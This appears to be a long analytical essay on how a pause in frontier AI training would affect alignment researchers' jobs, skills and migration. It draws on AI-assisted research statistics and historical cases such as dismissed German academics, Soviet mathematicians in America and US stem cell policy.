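A pause in training would leave researchers with the current models, unless it also put the labs out of business. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made one of the milder proposals. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a set of common limits on models, based partly on how well they predict text after the first stage of training. A lab would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone.

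Under such a rule, a lab that had reached a limit would have a commercial reason to employ more alignment researchers, since it could not train a stronger model until they had done their work. Their knowledge of the lab's own models would also become more valuable to it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees drawbacks in using text prediction as the measure but is eager to work on shared measures.

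If a pause closed the labs instead, researchers would lose access to models that exist only on the labs' computers. The evaluators would lose their free use of them, and much of what the staff knew about training would never reach anyone else. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise protects researchers if Anthropic stops selling an old model, but not if the company closes. A government that wanted alignment research to continue could require a closing lab to hand its weights to a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

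Open-weight models would remain available even if labs closed, because thousands of people already have copies. These models would support a good deal of interpretability and evaluation work. The 2023 warning that alignment research would deteriorate without new models to test ideas on is therefore much more convincing for a pause that closes labs than for one that only stops them from training new models.

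How quickly skills go out of date also depends on whether a pause covers all the frontier labs. A researcher who leaves for a bank while other labs continue may return after two years to models that work quite differently. If all the frontier labs have stopped, she will have less to catch up on, because the models will be roughly the ones she left. She will still be out of practice and will have missed whatever others learned about those models.

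### When AI does more of the research

AI systems now do some of the work that displaced researchers would offer. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

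According to IT之家, Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its July records, which it sorted into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI was doing. This measurement is weak because the company's models were grading their own contribution, but the rise since February is too large to dismiss.

Outside researchers agree that AI is speeding up the work, but not on how much. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. Kwa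 starts from an eightfold increase in the code each contributor adds per day, and assumes the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion.

What this does to the demand for researchers depends on how much more research their employers want:

researchers needed = research wanted ÷ research per person

Suppose a safety team has 20 people and AI doubles what each of them can do. The lab then needs only 15 people to do 50% more safety research, but 30 to do three times as much. The purpose of a pause is to get a lot of alignment research done quickly, so a rich lab could plausibly want three times as much.

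A nonprofit on a fixed budget is in a harder position because it has to pay for AI as well as salaries. With $4 million a year, it could employ 20 people at $200,000 each. If each person also used $100,000 of AI a year and did twice as much work, it could afford only 13 people. They would do the work of 26, which would help the field, but seven people would lose their jobs.

Researchers whose main skill is running experiments designed by others are the most likely to lose out to automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Running experiments has been one of the field's most portable skills, so automation may do the most damage to the skill that gives researchers their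 best alternatives. That would lower A in the stay-or-leave condition and make researchers cheaper to keep.

Researchers who choose the questions and judge the answers may become more valuable, because one person with good judgement can now direct work that used to need a team, and a mistake in what she asks for wastes much more effort. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and IT之家 reports that only the 50 or so most serious reach a human. Reviewing those 50 is important work, but the company does not need many people to do it.

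Their advantage may not last. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. By the end of a pause of several years, AI systems might be better than most people at both directing and doing research, unless the pause also stopped them from improving.

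Automation also changes which skills are portable. In a company survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers said they used Claude most often to fix errors and to learn about the company's code. If AI can explain an unfamiliar codebase in days, knowledge of one employer's code matters less, and changing jobs becomes easier. But people also learn by fixing errors themselves, so a junior researcher who leaves that work to AI could fall behind even while working at a lab. Anthropic raises the question of how staff will maintain their expertise and how newcomers will find mentors.

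However, a researcher's output now depends more on which AI systems they can use. Suppose a lab's unreleased model doubles a researcher's output, while the best model available to outsiders raises it by 60%. If she moves to a nonprofit, her output falls by 20% even though her skills are unchanged. Her new employer could make up the difference only if the lab let it use the better model.

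## Whether a small field breaks up, moves together or absorbs newcomers

One person's job change affects the others more in a field of about 600 technical researchers, many of whom have trained or worked together, than it would among 100,000 programmers. It can change both sides of their stay-or-leave condition. Someone who joins a trading firm can tell former colleagues what it pays and recommend them to her new manager, which raises A, the value of their best alternative. Her departure also makes her old team a less rewarding place to work, which lowers V, the non-pay value of their jobs.

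### How one departure leads to another

Suppose six researchers at a nonprofit each earn $200,000 a year. Each values the work itself at another $150,000 a year, plus $20,000 for every colleague who is still there. With all six present, staying is worth $450,000 a year to each. They have different outside offers and decide one after another whether to leave.

| Researcher | Best alternative, less cost of moving | Value of staying when they decide | Decision |
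|---|---|---|---|
| First | $460,000 | $450,000 | leaves |
| Second | $440,000 | $430,000 | leaves |
| Third | $420,000 | $410,000 | leaves |
| Fourth | $400,000 | $390,000 | leaves |
| Fifth | $380,000 | $370,000 | leaves |
| Sixth | $300,000 | $350,000 | stays |

Only the first researcher wanted to leave the original team, so a raise of just over $10,000 for that person would have kept all six. If the second researcher's alternative had been worth $425,000, only the first would have left. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) and showed that two groups with almost the same preferences can behave quite differently. Even a good survey of what alignment researchers intend to do in a pause might therefore predict the outcome badly.

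Scientists who stay can benefit when colleagues leave. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran (2014) studied the Soviet mathematicians who stayed behind when nearly 10% of their active colleagues emigrated after 1992. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people in their specialities who left, they published about 7% more, presumably because they had less competition. But those who had worked with the very best collaborators published about 8% less for every 10% of their collaborators who emigrated. By analogy, an alignment team might gain if a rival team that applies for the same grants left, but suffer badly if it lost the senior researcher its members work with every week.

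### Academics dismissed in Nazi Germany

The best evidence on how colleagues affect one another's moves comes from a far grimmer case, the dismissal of Jewish academics in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the government passed a law to remove them from their posts, and it applied to anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues traced 1,327 of the 1,370 academics who lost their positions in *Persecution and Escape* (2024). By January 1939, 74% of them had emigrated, compared with 31% of German Jews in general.

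Richard Courant, a leading mathematician at Göttingen, was among the first to leave. He spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. Dozens of colleagues still in Germany wrote to him for help. He found the mathematician Fritz John a temporary post at Cambridge, helped him get a permanent one in Kentucky and later brought him to New York.

Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether contacts like Courant made emigration more likely in general. For each academic, they counted the Jewish colleagues in the same subject and city between 1929 and 1933 who had gone abroad by January 1935. The average was 11. Two people in the same department could have different totals if they arrived or left at different times. Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for example, left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and was among the early emigrants, so mathematicians who were at Göttingen before he left had one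 more early contact abroad than those who came afterwards.

Comparing these totals directly could mislead, because a talented academic who had worked in several departments would know more early émigrés and would also find it easier to get a job abroad. To isolate the effect of the contacts, the researchers used the early dismissals of colleagues under the 1933 law. The law at first exempted academics who had been civil servants since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Most of them kept their posts until the Nuremberg laws of September 1935. A physicist whose former colleagues had mostly not fought at the front would therefore see more of them dismissed at once than one whose colleagues had, and would soon know more people abroad for reasons unrelated to his own ability.

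Having ten more early émigrés among their former colleagues raised academics' chance of emigrating by 1939 by 5 percentage points. Among those still in Germany at the start of 1935, the increase was about 14 points. The researchers put less weight on the larger figure because staying until then was partly a choice. As a check, they gave each academic a false set of colleagues from another subject and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. None of the false networks produced an effect as large as the real ones.

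Contacts had a much stronger effect on where people went. Ten more early émigrés in the United States or Britain raised the chance of emigrating to one of those countries by 43 percentage points and lowered the chance of going anywhere else by 30. Former colleagues had a 5% chance of later working in the same subject in the same foreign city, compared with 0.3% for academics who had not been colleagues. These results are less certain than the main one because the dismissals predict who left early but not which country they chose. People with similar interests may also have picked the same places independently.

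### When the motive is a job

The dismissed academics had lost their livelihoods, and their lives were soon in danger. Nearly all of them had reason to leave, so a contact abroad mattered mainly as a way out. An alignment researcher can stay in the country during a pause, and often in the profession. A colleague's departure would have to make leaving more attractive as well as easier, so each contact will probably have less effect on whether someone goes. Contacts could have just as strong an effect on where people go, because someone choosing between comfortable jobs is freer to follow friends than someone in danger, who takes whatever post is available.

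Academic posts were also scarce in the 1930s. In an earlier version of the study, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2021) point to widespread antisemitism abroad and the Great Depression. Felix Hausdorff, one of the founders of topology, asked the well-connected Courant for a fellowship so that he could emigrate, but Courant could not find one. Hausdorff killed himself in 1942 when he faced deportation. An alignment researcher today can find an ordinary software job without anyone's help, but a safety job is harder to get and may still depend on a contact.

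Contacts also help more when strangers can't easily judge someone's work. Ten more early émigré contacts raised the chance of emigration by 15 percentage points in the humanities and social sciences, but by only 3.5 in the natural sciences and medicine. Becker and colleagues think this is because foreign universities could assess a German chemist from his papers, while a historian needed someone to vouch for him.

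Alignment resembles the humanities in this respect, at least in hiring. In late 2025 MATS, the training programme whose alumni surveys appeared earlier, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

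Contacts lose value quickly. In the German study, ties to people who were still colleagues at the start of 1933 had about twice the effect of ties that had lapsed at least a year earlier. An alignment researcher who spent two years of a pause working at a bank would probably hear about fewer safety jobs and have fewer people ready to recommend her than when she left.

### Hubs and mentors

Many of the best-known alignment employers are in the San Francisco Bay Area (Anthropic, OpenAI and METR) or London (Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute). MATS runs its training programme in both places, with mentors from all six organisations. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 programme, which had about 100 mentors. Around 10% of MATS alumni have helped found startups, including Apollo, so a trainee's mentor may later become her employer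 or competitor.

In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, the most common answer. Thirty mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. MATS nevertheless concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is fair only if one adds the last three groups together.

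Other research also suggests that the field is close-knit. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that over 80% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned more with present harms such as bias. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming too uniform in its thinking. If a few respected people decided that safety work was pointless during a pause, many others might soon agree.

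The field looks much less concentrated on a broader definition. ETO's *AI safety*, part of a research almanac linked to CSET, attributes 21% of the world's English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024 (11,829 articles) to authors in the United States and 12% to authors in China. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, far more than 600 people could have written. Most of these authors would hardly be affected if a team in Berkeley broke up. The close ties are among the smaller group who work full-time at organisations known for safety, and they are also the most likely to lose a post or grant when a safety budget shrinks.

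Ties between collaborators could draw a group of researchers out of the field or keep them together in it. Suppose a senior researcher with a dozen recent collaborators loses her funding. If she joins a trading firm, she can tell them about its vacancies and vouch for them to her new employer. She can do the same if she joins a well-funded safety institute. Groups have already left OpenAI together to work on safety elsewhere.

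Displaced scientists have moved together before. In 1933 the Turkish government was rebuilding Istanbul University, and Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist who had fled Frankfurt, negotiated about thirty professorships there for dismissed German academics. Becker and colleagues count 51 who worked at the university between 1934 and 1945, more than at any other foreign university except Cambridge. But they count only 36 in all of Turkey in January 1945, so some had evidently left. Schwartz could offer posts within months of the first dismissals because the Turkish government was willing to pay for them.

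A donor who wanted to keep alignment researchers together could fund an institute, first hiring a few well-connected senior people and then letting them recruit the rest. The German results suggest that this could strongly affect where others go, provided the institute has posts for them. It would also need access to good models, or the senior researchers might not come. But if everyone worked at one institute and its donor ran out of money, the whole group would be looking for work at once.

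### Whether safety work could use capabilities researchers

A long pause could leave thousands of capabilities researchers with less to do, and some would move into safety. If even 5% of the 20,900 people whom Zeki Data tracked did so, they would outnumber the technical safety staff in the 2025 count.

The organisations MATS interviewed could not have taken in newcomers quickly. They mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations with money to spend still turned down promising applicants. They preferred people who could choose a research problem and work on it with little help. A few larger organisations had supervisors available but no permission to hire.

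Supervision would limit growth most at the beginning. Suppose 100 people in the field can supervise, each can take on three newcomers a year, and newcomers need supervision for only one year, after which some can supervise others. The table shows how many newcomers the field could take.

| Share of newcomers able to supervise after a year | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
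| 10% | 300 | 390 | 507 |
| 20% | 300 | 480 | 768 |
| 50% | 300 | 750 | 1,875 |

These inputs are guesses. The first year is the same in every row because the field has to begin with the supervisors it already has. The quality of the newcomers matters only later, but it has a large effect by the third year. Experienced capabilities researchers might be closer to the bottom row than new graduates are, since many have managed teams and know how to run large experiments. They may lack judgement about which safety problems are worth studying, which the interviewees considered the hardest skill to teach.

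Labs can move their own staff into safety work more easily than nonprofits can take on newcomers. MATS distinguishes research on new safety ideas from the work of building those ideas into products, which requires making a model less harmful without making it worse at following instructions or writing code. Labs mostly fill the product jobs with their existing engineers, who already know the company's systems. Anthropic could therefore move more than 100 people into alignment, security and related work during its six-week delay, but a nonprofit would struggle to find supervisors for that many people even with more time.

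The interviewees also expected automation to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. They said experienced engineers noticed when AI had written badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. This again favours capabilities researchers from the labs over new graduates.

MATS conducted only 23 interviews and describes its findings as impressions, not measurements. It chose the organisations itself and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. It also has an interest in concluding that the field needs better training. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advert, says that MATS directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety research and calls reducing AI risk the world's most talent-constrained problem. But the shortage of supervisors is probably real, because MATS also reports that employers have no room for many of the juniors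 it trains, which does not flatter its own programme.

### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

American mathematics had to absorb a sudden inflow of Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) identified 336 of these émigrés, equal to about 1% of the 29,392 Americans in the study. From 1992 to 2008, the émigrés each published on average 20 more papers than an American colleague.

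Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation for decades and specialised in different subjects from Americans. They wrote a great deal about differential equations, for example, and little about statistics. The émigrés soon produced about 12% of American papers in the most typically Soviet subjects, but less than 4% in the most typically American ones. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with the Soviets' with those whose work did not.

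Between 1992 and 1999, the quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most published about 4,015 papers a year, a fifth fewer than the roughly 5,060 expected from their earlier output. They also wrote fewer of the most highly cited papers. Those with the least overlap published more than expected.

Many of the Americans affected changed jobs or stopped publishing. At universities that hired an émigré, mathematicians were about 5 percentage points more likely to leave, and those who moved usually went to places that produced far less research. Young mathematicians, few of whom had permanent posts, suffered most. In 1991 unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12%.

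Borjas and Doran also calculate that the inflow reduced the average American's output by about a third, but that figure is misleading because it compares someone whose work matched Soviet mathematics perfectly with someone whose work was unrelated to it. Hardly anyone was at either extreme. Among Americans who supervised students, the average overlap was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By the study's estimate, someone with that overlap would have lost about 0.2 papers over 17 years, compared with 2.2 for someone with a perfect match.

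Competition for jobs cannot explain the whole decline either. The most exposed quarter published over 1,000 fewer papers a year, while the émigrés published only 371 a year in the United States. Mathematicians who had stayed in Russia could now submit to Western journals too, so they competed for space in those journals without taking anyone's job.

Some Americans gained. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor offered help. Students with an émigré supervisor later published more than their contemporaries at the same universities. Americans who wrote papers with the émigrés also avoided the drop in highly cited work, although the émigrés may have chosen the strongest partners. The total output of American mathematics hardly changed, because the émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones their colleagues no longer published.

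### Why crowding depends on jobs and computing power

The Soviet mathematicians who came to America brought ideas, but universities did not create many more posts for them. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help the newcomers settle, and all of them refused.

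In their later study, Borjas and Doran set out a model of what happens when researchers enter a field. In its simplest form, and for small changes, it is:

change in output per researcher = φ × m + s × (k − m)

Here m is the percentage growth in the number of researchers, k is the growth in the resources they use (such as posts and computing power), and s is the share of output that depends on those resources. The parameter φ measures how much more productive everyone becomes when the number of people having ideas rises by 1%.

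Suppose the number of alignment researchers grows by 10%, with φ at 0.1 and s at 0.4. If resources stay fixed, output per researcher falls by 3%. If posts and computing power also grow by 10%, it rises by 1%. Resources would have to grow by 7.5% to leave existing researchers no worse off. Even with fixed resources, total output would rise by about 7%, so the field could benefit while many of its members did less well. The values of φ and s for alignment are unknown, however, and American mathematics did not show even this gain in total output.

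Researchers should crowd each other out less in alignment than in mathematics. A mathematician loses something when a rival proves the theorem first, but two teams that independently test whether a model is deceptive can both be useful, because the second result helps show whether the first was right. However, both teams still need a model to test and computers to run it on.

A paused lab would have plenty of computing power, since the chips it had set aside for training its next model would be free. It would also already be paying its capabilities researchers. If it let them use those chips for safety research, the resources for safety work would grow along with the number of people doing it, and the existing safety team would have little reason to fear the newcomers. A lab that had lost revenue might instead rent out the chips and make its capabilities researchers compete for existing safety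 posts.

Nonprofits would find it harder to absorb capabilities researchers. Hiring 1,000 of them at $200,000 each would cost $200 million a year, about three times what it would cost to pay everyone at the nonprofits and startups in the 2025 count. Nonprofits would also have to pay for computing power, and researchers used to a frontier lab's computers would soon want more than the $12,000 that MATS budgets for each trainee's computing over the summer. That amount would run the trillion-parameter model described earlier for about 12 days.

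If funding did not grow, people at the start of their careers would probably lose the most, as they did in mathematics. In the first year of the example, the field could supervise 300 newcomers, and all of them might be experienced engineers from the labs. That year's graduates of the training programmes would then find no places in the field, even though some of them might have become better alignment researchers than those engineers.

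## Whether labs in non-pausing countries would take them

If only some countries paused, there would still be frontier jobs abroad. The closest precedent is the American restriction on embryonic stem cell research in 2001, which left scientists in countries such as Britain, Israel and Singapore free to continue. Very few American stem cell scientists seem to have moved abroad, though policymakers worried for years that they would.

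### Stem cell scientists after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells, which American researchers first isolated in 1998, can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. He said more than sixty would qualify, but five years later only 21 did. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money, as long as they did not use federally funded buildings or equipment.

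These limits applied to the people doing the controversial research, so their counterparts in an AI pause would be capabilities researchers. Alignment researchers would be more like the biologists whose own work remained legal but who shared budgets and colleagues with the people affected.

Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists in autumn 2005 and, soon afterwards, 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields. Among those who ran labs, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the other researchers. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more inclined to leave. Only about a third of the stem cell scientists Levine contacted replied, and those who wanted to move may have been more likely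 to reply.

Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006), quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that stem cell lab heads were 1.6 times as likely as other lab heads to have received a job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad. About 12% had offers both at home and abroad, which implies that fewer than 2% of lab heads in other fields did. A reader of the blog objected that fashionable fields always attract more offers. BioEdge's *Are stem cell scientists migrating?* also points out that there were too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions.

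California was competing with foreign countries for stem cell scientists. In November 2004 its voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. Although lawsuits were still holding up the money, about 34% of the job offers that stem cell scientists reported were in California, compared with 11% for other researchers. Levine thought the state had helped to prevent emigration. He told Capitol Weekly, in *Study sees stem-cell gold rush*, that most scientists would stay in the country if they had a choice.

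Levine's *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010) found that stem cell scientists tended to prefer countries with permissive policies. Singapore appealed particularly to them. China appealed to American biomedical researchers generally, but mostly to members of the Chinese diaspora. The pattern is similar in AI. CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* surveyed people with AI doctorates from American universities, and everyone who had considered going to China instead was born there.

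Publication records from 1998 to 2008 give a better idea of what stem cell scientists did, because a new address on someone's papers usually means they moved. Among human embryonic stem cell researchers who moved to another city, the share going abroad rose briefly in 2003, but this may have been chance. The share going to California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%.

By 2008 stem cell research was disproportionately concentrated in states that supported it, though new laws had only a small effect on where researchers moved. Research can shift from one place to another without anyone relocating if scientists in the first place drop a subject and scientists in the second take it up.

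American output did suffer for a few years. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) counted the American and foreign papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells. For comparison, they did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that Americans had also pioneered in 1998 but that the policy did not affect. If American citations fell behind foreign ones for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

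By this measure, American output was 35 to 40% below the expected level, and about 60% below it in 2003, the worst year. It then recovered, and by 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. When Furman and colleagues instead compared embryonic stem cell research with other stem cell research, the fall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor comparison because labs could easily switch between the two.

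Most of the recovery came from scientists who worked around the limits without leaving. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American papers with foreign co-authors were unaffected after 2001, so a scientist with a friend in an Israeli lab could stay in the field without moving to Israel.

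Capabilities researchers would find a pause harder to avoid than stem cell scientists found Bush's restrictions. Bush limited only federal funding, whereas a law against large training runs would apply regardless of who funded them, and no American state could offer an exemption. More capabilities researchers might therefore go abroad than the stem cell case suggests. But even if hardly anyone left, frontier work could shift to the countries that allowed it. Alignment researchers could work legally at home, much as stem cell scientists could with private money, so they would have less reason to emigrate.

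### What scientists say and what they do

In March 2025, after the Trump administration had cut science funding, the journal *Nature* polled its readers. According to the magazine *Eos*, 75.3% of the roughly 1,600 respondents were considering leaving the United States. Readers chose whether to take part, and those already looking for jobs abroad had more reason to respond. The roughly 1,200 who said they were considering leaving are also less than 0.1% of the country's two million or so researchers.

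A survey of young biomedical researchers is more useful because it covered how their plans had changed. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* reports that in March 2025, 72% expected to stay in the country, while 93% said they would have expected to six months earlier. But only 916 of more than 13,000 people replied, and Raffaella Sadun, one of the survey's authors, warned that people don't always do what they intend.

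Some of the best figures on actual departures come from the American Institute of Physics, which asks new physics PhDs each winter where they are living. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) gives the latest results.

| New physics PhDs living abroad the following winter | Before | Graduates of 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens | about 5% (graduates of 2022–23) | almost 12% |
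| Other nationalities | about 16% (graduates of 2023–24) | about 29% |

The one-year increase for foreigners was the largest in about three decades of data. Still, 88% of American citizens in this group stayed, even though they were at the point in a career when people are most likely to move. The institute did not ask why people left. Some of the foreigners may have wanted to stay but been unable to get a visa or a job.

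There is less data on established researchers. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, cites a survey in which 13% of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers said their labs had lost people to other countries. The share of scientists who left is presumably much lower, since losing one person is enough for a lab to count. Michigan Public (2026) reports that American scientists sent nearly a third more applications for jobs abroad in early 2025 than a year earlier and names several prominent brain researchers who have taken posts in Britain.

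Many of the others may have found nowhere to go. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* describes more than a hundred recruitment schemes in Europe alone. But the pilot of Choose Europe for Science, one of the best known, will fund only hundreds of researchers from around the world. One scientist quoted by Eos would have left "in a heartbeat" but found very few jobs abroad in their specialism.

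Far more Russian scientists told an American survey that they would consider working in a rogue state than moved to one. If three-quarters of alignment researchers said they would consider emigrating during a pause, a funder would learn very little about how many would leave. The number of suitable jobs abroad would be a better guide.

### Where the jobs would be

Capabilities researchers and alignment researchers would find their best opportunities in different countries. This table covers only the main employers, and its entries are judgements.

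| Place | Who trains large models | Who employs alignment researchers | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, the AI Security Institute | Might join an American pause; nationality and security checks for public posts |
| Canada | Cohere | University groups, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | Few posts; might also join |
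| France | Mistral | Very few | Lower pay; European rules |
| China | Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Universities and state-backed institutes, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory | Language, politics, American export rules |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | Very few | Dependence on American chips |

Britain has the most alignment jobs outside the United States, but it is a close US ally and might well pause at the same time. China is the most likely to continue and has the strongest labs outside the United States. In July 2026, the same month that employees of frontier companies asked for tools to slow AI development, the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Some rankings placed it alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026).

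Amodei's plan seeks agreement with authoritarian governments last, so Chinese labs could go on hiring while American ones slowed down. Neither that plan nor the employees' statement came with a Chinese promise to slow down too. Earlier, in July 2025, the Chinese government had published a plan for global AI governance that called for international cooperation on risks, but the next month it set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. Neither document limited the training of powerful models.

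Even so, Chinese companies might not want thousands of foreign model-builders. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a recruiter who thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big internet companies in a year, many of them for startups or for traditional industries that wanted to adopt AI. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model-building team, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. A Chinese lab that wants experienced staff can often hire them from another Chinese company.

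The best-paid specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan a year (about $2.8 million), but pay there is usually much lower than in the United States. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times those at Chinese technology companies. At that ratio, the Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's $1.28 million average would be roughly $430,000 to $640,000. That would be a large pay cut for a capabilities researcher at Anthropic but still more than twice an American nonprofit's $200,000.

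An alignment researcher would have trouble getting a Chinese company to pay that much for the same work. The people ChinaTechNews names worked on infrastructure, data and visual AI. Chinese companies employ safety staff, but much of their work is making chatbots comply with the government's content rules. Universities and state-backed institutes do most of the research that is closer to Western alignment. China produces a good deal of this research, including 12% of the English-language AI safety articles in ETO's count, but existing Chinese researchers could probably fill most of the posts.

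Government AI safety bodies elsewhere also restrict whom they hire. The European AI Office, the largest non-technical employer in the 2025 count, generally hires only EU citizens. British civil service posts are normally open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans. The AI Security Institute has said in job adverts that it may be able to make exceptions, but applicants must still pass security checks, which are harder for people who have not lived in Britain for several years. An American alignment researcher would often find it easier to join a private lab in London than the institute.

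### Foreign researchers at American labs

A pause could force some researchers to leave the United States even if they wanted to stay. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 of the new researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). That group is small and unusually distinguished, but Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, reports that about 70% of all college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley are foreign-born.

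Many foreign-born researchers are now citizens or permanent residents, so they don't need a visa and can look for work for as long as they like. There are no good figures on how many alignment researchers still depend on an employer's sponsorship.

The 60-day limit for H-1B holders who lose their jobs also applies to the many researchers who hold an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability. Either group can use the time to change immigration status instead. Sixty days is enough for someone with several offers, and an H-1B holder can generally start a new job as soon as the new employer files the application. A safety nonprofit with money and an immigration lawyer could hire a displaced researcher within weeks.

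A personal grant would not be enough, because the visa requires an employer. Soros could give $500 directly to a physicist in Novosibirsk, but independent fellowships for displaced alignment researchers in Berkeley would not help many of those with the least time to find a new job. A donor would need to find a university or nonprofit willing to employ them. Otherwise, visa holders might take the first ordinary software job they were offered, leaving the field to stay in the country. The NIH study weakly supports this, since foreign-born staff seemed more likely than Americans to stay employed after a funding gap.

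Returning to the United States can also be expensive. In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. While a fee like that applies, a lab or nonprofit would hesitate to bring back someone who had gone home to Bangalore during a pause.

China is trying to attract foreign researchers with a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), but few have responded. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had made the opposite journey.

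### Who has actually gone to China

Most leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of authors from the 2019 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere.

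This happened despite visa delays, espionage investigations and the rapid improvement of China's own labs. The evidence is reassuring, but it comes from a period when American frontier labs were expanding, and a national pause would remove one of the main attractions for capabilities researchers. Nearly half of the 87 were professors, who would probably have kept their posts in any case.

Those who did return had a large effect for their number. Yang Zhilin finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019 and could have gone to Apple or taken a postdoc at Stanford or MIT, but he went back to China, where he founded Moonshot in 2023. His supervisor recalled that Yang would have regretted not trying to start a company. One person like this can create hundreds of frontier jobs. A pause could therefore help foreign labs a lot even if almost all researchers stayed at home.

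More recent figures show a much larger change in where top AI researchers work, but this doesn't necessarily mean that many emigrated. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the think tank Carnegie China calculated that China's share of these researchers rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while America's fell from 46.4% to 34.2%. Suppose America has 100 top researchers and China has 50. If 100 new ones emerge, 80 in China and 20 in America, America's share falls from 67% to 48% without anyone moving.

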